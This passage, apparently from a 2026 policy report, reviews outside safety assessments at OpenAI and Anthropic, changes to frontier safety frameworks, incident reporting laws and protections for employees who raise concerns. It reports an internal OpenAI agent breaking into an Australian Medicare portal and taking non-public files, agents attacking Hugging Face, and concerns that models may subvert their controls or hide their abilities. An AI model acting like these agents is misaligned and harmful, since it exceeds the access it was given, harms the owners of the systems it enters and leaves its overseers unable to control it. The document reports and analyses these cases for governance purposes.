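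The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most awkward of these terms, because the worst known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, involved agents running on experimental models. The public will learn nothing from Transluce about models of that kind. The committee, however, will receive the full report, which will give it evidence it badly needs from outside OpenAI's management, even if OpenAI chose the assessor.

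An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI's staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a week, for example, Apollo might be able to verify that from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though perhaps not how serious it was.

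These terms are better in one respect than those of 2025, when publications needed OpenAI's approval. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, and both organisations can describe how OpenAI's restrictions affected their work. However, all four pilots concentrate on how models behave during training and internal use. Nobody is embedded to check how ChatGPT responds to teenagers, even though Transluce also researches child safety.

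### Is this employee-level access?

None of the four outside assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which will probably discourage anyone whose concern is about a manager.

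OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, a manager at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to a White House accord and did not mention the promise.

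Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best partly answer its question about training, and could not tell whether models had tried to subvert their controls while OpenAI's staff were using them. Part of the disagreement may be about timing, since Apollo's assessment has two stages.

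Apollo had warned of this kind of trouble in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published in September 2026. It said that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo could at least complain publicly, because OpenAI had agreed to let it discuss the limits of its work. That agreement has therefore had some value even before either of Apollo's reports has appeared.

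### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic was the first to give an outside assessor access, and Amodei has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. But in its March pilot, one person looked at only part of one monitoring system.

METR also assessed several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and the companies approved which private information it could disclose. The assessment covered companies rather than particular models, and METR intends to repeat it periodically, whether or not a company is about to launch a model.

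In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its AI development. NPR reports that the findings alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. An ordinary pre-release test would probably not have produced these findings, because they concern how a company works rather than what a finished model can do.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, can still decide how much its assessors see and can end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary assessments expose participating companies to embarrassment and lawsuits while protecting those that refuse. They point to an Illinois measure, SB 315, that would reduce this disadvantage by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they are complying with its rules on safety frameworks.

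## Written safety frameworks and incident reports

Auditors and outside assessors usually check a company's handling of catastrophic risks against its own safety framework, a published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit those risks. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them, but some governments now impose duties related to them and can fine companies that don't comply.

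### One threshold, step by step

Most frameworks rely on if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have a matching safeguard in place. Each rule also needs a test for the capability and a consequence if the safeguard is missing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of early December, has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

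It is difficult to test whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with their help. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore acted as if its models might have crossed the threshold, and switched on the matching safeguards in May 2025.

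Those safeguards include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with what outsiders had found between April and September 2026. The company wanted the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders combined, and judged in October that it had met this goal.

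Suppose somebody publishes a reliable way past the filters, and engineers need three weeks to block it. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections at least as strong as before, but it does not guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting. It would have to disclose a noteworthy lapse, generally in its next Risk Report, a public assessment issued every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide whether the model stayed available in the meantime. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but the policy does not require it to pause at this threshold.

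### Harms outside the frameworks

Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Other companies set similar limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

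AI developers mostly leave self-harm, discrimination, fraud and breaches of privacy to usage policies, ordinary product tests and features such as parental controls. A usage policy mainly restricts customers, so it lets a company ban a fraudster but does little when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a teenager who has broken no rule. It also doesn't normally specify a test result that would make the company hold back a product.

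This division affects who hears about a problem. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which cover catastrophic risks, go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A director who wanted equally regular reports on self-harm would have to ask for them separately.

### The SaferAI study

In December 2025, Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, published scores for the frameworks of twelve companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI). The team used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each one from 0 to 100 percent. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work.

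The median score among the twelve companies was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent. Companies could therefore make much of the possible improvement by adopting practices that at least one of them has already put in writing.

Governance had the largest gap between ordinary and best practice. The median framework scored 20 percent, while one that combined the best parts of every framework would score 75 percent.

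| Practice | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A set procedure for deciding whether to proceed | 75%, shared by six companies | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored zero |
| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | The median was zero |
| A group that advises management on risk | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver scored 25% |
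| A central team coordinating all AI risk work | NVIDIA, 50% | Nobody else scored above 25% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic scored 75%, for reviews of procedure only |
| A board committee overseeing risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |

Most companies have written down how they will make decisions, but far fewer have assigned anyone to challenge those decisions. Anthropic scores highly for having a risk officer, but the score needs qualifying because Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes decisions or checks them. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the officer does both. The officer approves decisions about models together with the chief executive, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives reports of violations, though staff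 can also report to others. In the three lines model, a risk officer who challenges managers would not normally share the final decision with them.

Companies also often weaken their promises by writing that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and the study scores such phrases lower than firm commitments. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

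The study scores documents, so it can't show what companies do. Careful staff wouldn't make up for a vague framework, and a developer would score well for detailed promises even if it ignored them. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The scores also don't measure how good a practice is, so a company gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is far too high.

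The ranking depends on what the assessors choose to count. In SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than frameworks, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but it published its reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check for favouritism. Its score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

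### How the rules have changed

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The trust has no veto and no waiting period is required, so Anthropic could loosen a rule on the day of a launch that the old rule would have prevented.

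| Date | Document | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Training pauses if safeguards fall behind the models' abilities |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No release of models still rated "high" risk after safeguards; no further development of those still rated "critical" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Keeps the ban on proceeding without safeguards; replaces fixed tests with a broader case for safety |
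| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Stops tracking persuasion; lets OpenAI adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Removes the promise to pause regardless of rivals; adds Risk Reports and public safety goals |
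| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause; lets the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May and July 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4 | Redefine the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research |

Some of these changes were responses to experience. Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy lists several lapses during the first year, including a set of tests that the company finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company then doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it thought frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also meant that Anthropic had loosened its own deadlines after missing one.

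The change on insiders is harder to judge because Anthropic made it in the same month that it first applied the security standard in question. Anthropic argued that a weapon was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have accepted it if the old standard had been easy to meet.

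### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards cannot keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

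Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, the US government had done little about AI safety, and the highest levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND Corporation report, for example, described security against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic added in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

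The ambiguity of the tests supports both sides. A rule to pause at a threshold is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. But Anthropic replaced that rule with its executives' judgement that a model's benefits justify its risks, which outsiders will find even harder to check.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*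 that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable itself, but he prefers an open retreat to the company quietly breaking its promise later.

The defence is right that the power to amend existed from the start. This is a good reason not to rely on any developer's promise to pause, because a pledge that the board can withdraw may restrain managers but doesn't bind the company.

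The Risk Reports give outsiders more to challenge than the old policy did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in a series of claims that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It then lists ways this argument could fail, including that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

Anthropic also delayed a model after dropping its pledge. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company put off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards, and that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026),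 Anthropic's chief executive still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He presents the company's steps as voluntary, which would leave its executives free to decide when to resume.

### Rivals and moving thresholds

Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both dependent on its rivals. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. If just one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could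 copy at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

The most common situation is probably a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In that case, the policy does not require a delay. It requires only that managers get approval from the board and the trust if they rely heavily on the danger from rivals to justify their decision.

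OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 80 percent, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 81 percent. Most of the protection therefore depends on how honestly OpenAI judges the overall risk.

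OpenAI reasons that holding back may achieve little once the same danger is available elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to competitors, they could all weaken their standards. OpenAI's framework still calls for halting development of models at its highest level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. As written, this is firmer than Anthropic's current policy.

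A company can also change when a rule applies by redefining a threshold. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

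In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that overall progress must speed up to meet this part of the threshold. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and the tools bring it back to 9. The tools have doubled the rate from what it would have been, but the model doesn't meet the threshold's requirement because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's choice makes sense because it wants to identify the start of runaway acceleration. But the definition also determines when its promises to delay apply and when a heavily redacted Risk Report must go to an outside reviewer. These definitions have practical consequences, since the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

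### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

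| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Describe and use practices that ensure the company follows its framework | Largely the same | Assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |
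| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code has the most demanding requirements for a company's internal organisation. Its four kinds of responsibility resemble the three lines model with a board committee added. Signatories must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must encourage a culture in which staff can question decisions about risk. The two state laws let a company choose its own governance practices, so neither requires a risk officer, an internal audit unit or a safety committee.

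California's SB 53 gives a developer's safety framework some legal force but may encourage vague wording. A developer that promises to test every model before release breaks the law if it skips a test, which it could hardly do if it had said only that it "may" test. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can also amend its framework, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

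The state penalties are small for companies of this size. The hypothetical developer whose new model brings in $10 million a day would earn back a $1 million fine in under two and a half hours. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models three percent of their revenue. For Anthropic, three percent of annualized revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1.3 billion, enough to affect a launch decision.

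### Reporting incidents

An incident report can cover anything that goes wrong, including dangers that the company did not foresee when it wrote its safety framework. The same form can be used for a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and an agent that broke into a computer system. In both cases it can record what happened, which model was involved, who was affected, when staff found out and what they did. A single unauthorised break-in should trigger a report, but a chatbot's everyday bad answers should trigger one only when their rate rises.

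Like the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website concerns both present harms and catastrophic risks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges emails and messages released in parliament into a timeline, which shows where the delays occurred.

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
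- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the portal was vulnerable.
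- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

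The prime minister's office heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record the breach, and at least 29 more to notify the agency. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. If a 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, the agency would have received the warning by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner, while a 15-day deadline would have saved two weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so better monitoring could have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

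SB 53's deadline probably did not apply. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as an event such as loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. On the known facts, the breach fits none of these. Even if the deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, not the agency whose portal its agent had entered.

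Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's safety framework 10 percent for sharing information with governments and other companies, because it didn't specify what OpenAI would share. Anthropic's and G42's frameworks scored 90 percent on the same criterion.

Without waiting for a law, a company could adopt a rule for when one of its agents enters an outside system without permission. Staff would have to warn the system's owner within three days of finding out, and keep trying until a named person confirmed receiving the warning. They would also send the same report to the board's safety committee, even if the agent had taken nothing valuable, because the directors need to know that the agent got out.

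## How employees can raise concerns

A rule that requires companies to report security breaches won't work if the engineer who notices one keeps quiet. Staff usually see a danger first, because they run the tests, read the logs and answer the complaints. They also have leverage, because rivals compete to hire them and they are hard to replace. They can use it to push for caution, as OpenAI's researchers did over GPT-6.1 Astra, or to oppose their own board, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

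Well-known researchers are hard to replace, which protects them when they raise concerns. A contractor who reads chatbot conversations about self-harm may see present harms just as early, but she has far less of this protection because the company can replace her within a week.

### Five routes and what they cost

| Route | What it can achieve | What it may cost the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | A repair before launch, by people who can see all the evidence | Little if the channel works; a stalled career or the job if it doesn't |
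| Report to a regulator | An investigation with power to demand documents | The job, if the report falls outside the law's protection |
| Public disclosure | Pressure from customers, journalists and lawmakers | The job, a lawsuit over confidential information, possibly shares |
| Resignation in protest | Attention, and freedom to give an opinion | Salary, unvested shares and any influence inside |
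| Collective pressure | Evidence that many staff object, whom the company can't easily replace | Little for each signatory, more for the organisers |

An internal report is best for most technical faults, because publicly describing a flaw in a weapons filter, for example, would help attackers. It achieves much less when managers already know about the danger and have decided to accept it. The employee then disagrees with the managers' decision but has nothing new to tell them, and needs someone with the authority to overrule them.

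### What an internal channel needs

Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If only four people saw a failed test, a manager can narrow the source of an anonymous report about it to those four. Letting more employees read test results makes the source harder to identify. An outside hotline that passes messages both ways also lets investigators ask the employee questions without learning who they are.

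A report must go to someone who understands it and doesn't answer to the person it concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that the company protected its models poorly against espionage, and he shared it with the board after a security incident. He says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information, and denied that the concerns he raised were the reason. Whoever is right about the dismissal, a company should state in writing that any employee may contact the safety committee without a manager's permission.

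The recipient also needs a deadline for replying. Without one, an employee can't tell a slow investigation from a report that nobody has read, or know when it is reasonable to take the matter further.

Protection from retaliation depends heavily on who has to prove what. Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up, and most people have done something at work that could justify a dismissal. An employee who must prove the company's motive will often lose. She has a much better chance if she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision, and the company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway.

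Deciding which concerns should be reportable is difficult. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but a company can legally train a model that its staff consider dangerous. A channel that accepted every disagreement about research would soon be overwhelmed. A workable rule might cover any breach of the company's published safety promises, plus anything that a colleague with the same information could reasonably consider a serious danger to people's lives or health. This would include a model that encourages a teenager to commit suicide as well as one that could help someone make a deadly pathogen.

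### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press reported on the terms, OpenAI backed down and said it would release former staff from them.

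In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter that VentureBeat reproduced in full. They asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested pay because of such criticism
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
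- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The signatories were worried about inequality and misinformation as well as human extinction, so their proposal covered both present harms and catastrophic risks. The last commitment is the most contentious because each employee would have to judge when the other routes had failed. A company can reasonably fear that someone will decide this too early, but it can reduce that risk by providing an adequate internal process, which the signatories accepted that staff should use first.

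OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed, credited the company with dropping the exit terms but wrote on X that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", the South China Morning Post reported.

### What companies promise now

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later in 2024, and its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets employees use that policy to report breaches of the framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to reach a director if the report concerned the officer. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to keep people from publicly raising safety concerns. Under version 3.4, staff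 can still report to the officer but can also go to others.

These promises have the same limits as the frameworks they belong to. An Anthropic employee who believes the company has skipped a test for biological weapons can report a breach of the policy, but a colleague who thinks the chatbot handles self-harm badly must use the ordinary complaints procedure.

### Who the law protects

California's SB 53 is the main American law written to help AI developers' employees raise concerns. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to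 the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except that a director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about it.

That is a good channel by the standards above, but few people are entitled to use it, because SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who happens to find the same evidence may not qualify.

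SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Suppose a product manager learns that her company's age checks mistake one teenager in ten for an adult, and that over a year the chatbot has encouraged 60 of these teenagers, in separate conversations, to hurt themselves. The law gives her no protection, both because the harm did not occur in a single incident and because her job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents.

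California's general whistleblower law might help her. It protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, so she would have a case if the company had told parents that its age checks were reliable. If it had promised nothing, she might have no protection.

Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and a law that covers only catastrophic risks wouldn't give her a hearing on the question.

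European rules are broader. The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may instead go straight to the authorities. They may go public if nobody acts in time or if the danger to the public is imminent. The directive already covered product safety, consumer protection and privacy, and the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules from August 2026. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool but would probably struggle to hold an American employer to the European ban on retaliation.

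Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. It would go further than SB 53 by protecting staff who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids the conduct. The product manager could plausibly rely on the words "public health". Employees who won their cases could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would not protect someone who went straight to a newspaper. Federal proposals were still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to expand them.

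For now, securities law may give employees a useful way to raise concerns. An employee who knows that a company has misled investors about its safety tests can report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. This route requires a false statement by the company, so it doesn't cover a danger that the company has honestly disclosed.

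### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety group, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

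OpenAI's account is less specific. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publicly link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

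The three replied with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each tells a different story:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
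- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior people supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says that OpenAI faulted her for opening an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

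They also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details, such as the privacy of other staff or the risk of a lawsuit. A company may also dismiss safety researchers for a genuine breach. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't know what to avoid, so their safest response is to tell outside assessors as little as possible. That weakens the assessments even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

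SB 53 would be little help to an employee in Korbak's position. The law doesn't protect disclosures to a private evaluator such as METR, and Korbak presents his contact with METR as authorised work, not as whistleblowing. He and his former colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The Safety and Security Committee could also read the investigation's file in confidence and tell staff whether the evidence supported the stated reason for dismissal. Ideally, it would do this before the company dismissed anyone who worked on safety.

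### A resignation and a letter

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September with a post on X. He warned of unsafe development practices and said that people underestimated what AI could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

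People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that it was new for important staff who were staying to agree publicly. Within days, unnamed sources said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill that three senators were working on, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

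Coxon had far more visible influence on politicians than on any particular decision at Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that public attention also grew because the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown soon afterwards, so Coxon was not responsible for all of it. A tenth resignation with the same warning would probably attract fewer reporters than the first, and each resignation removes a worried employee from the company.

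Employees who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had lost much less. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,171. About a third of the signatories, 394, worked at OpenAI.

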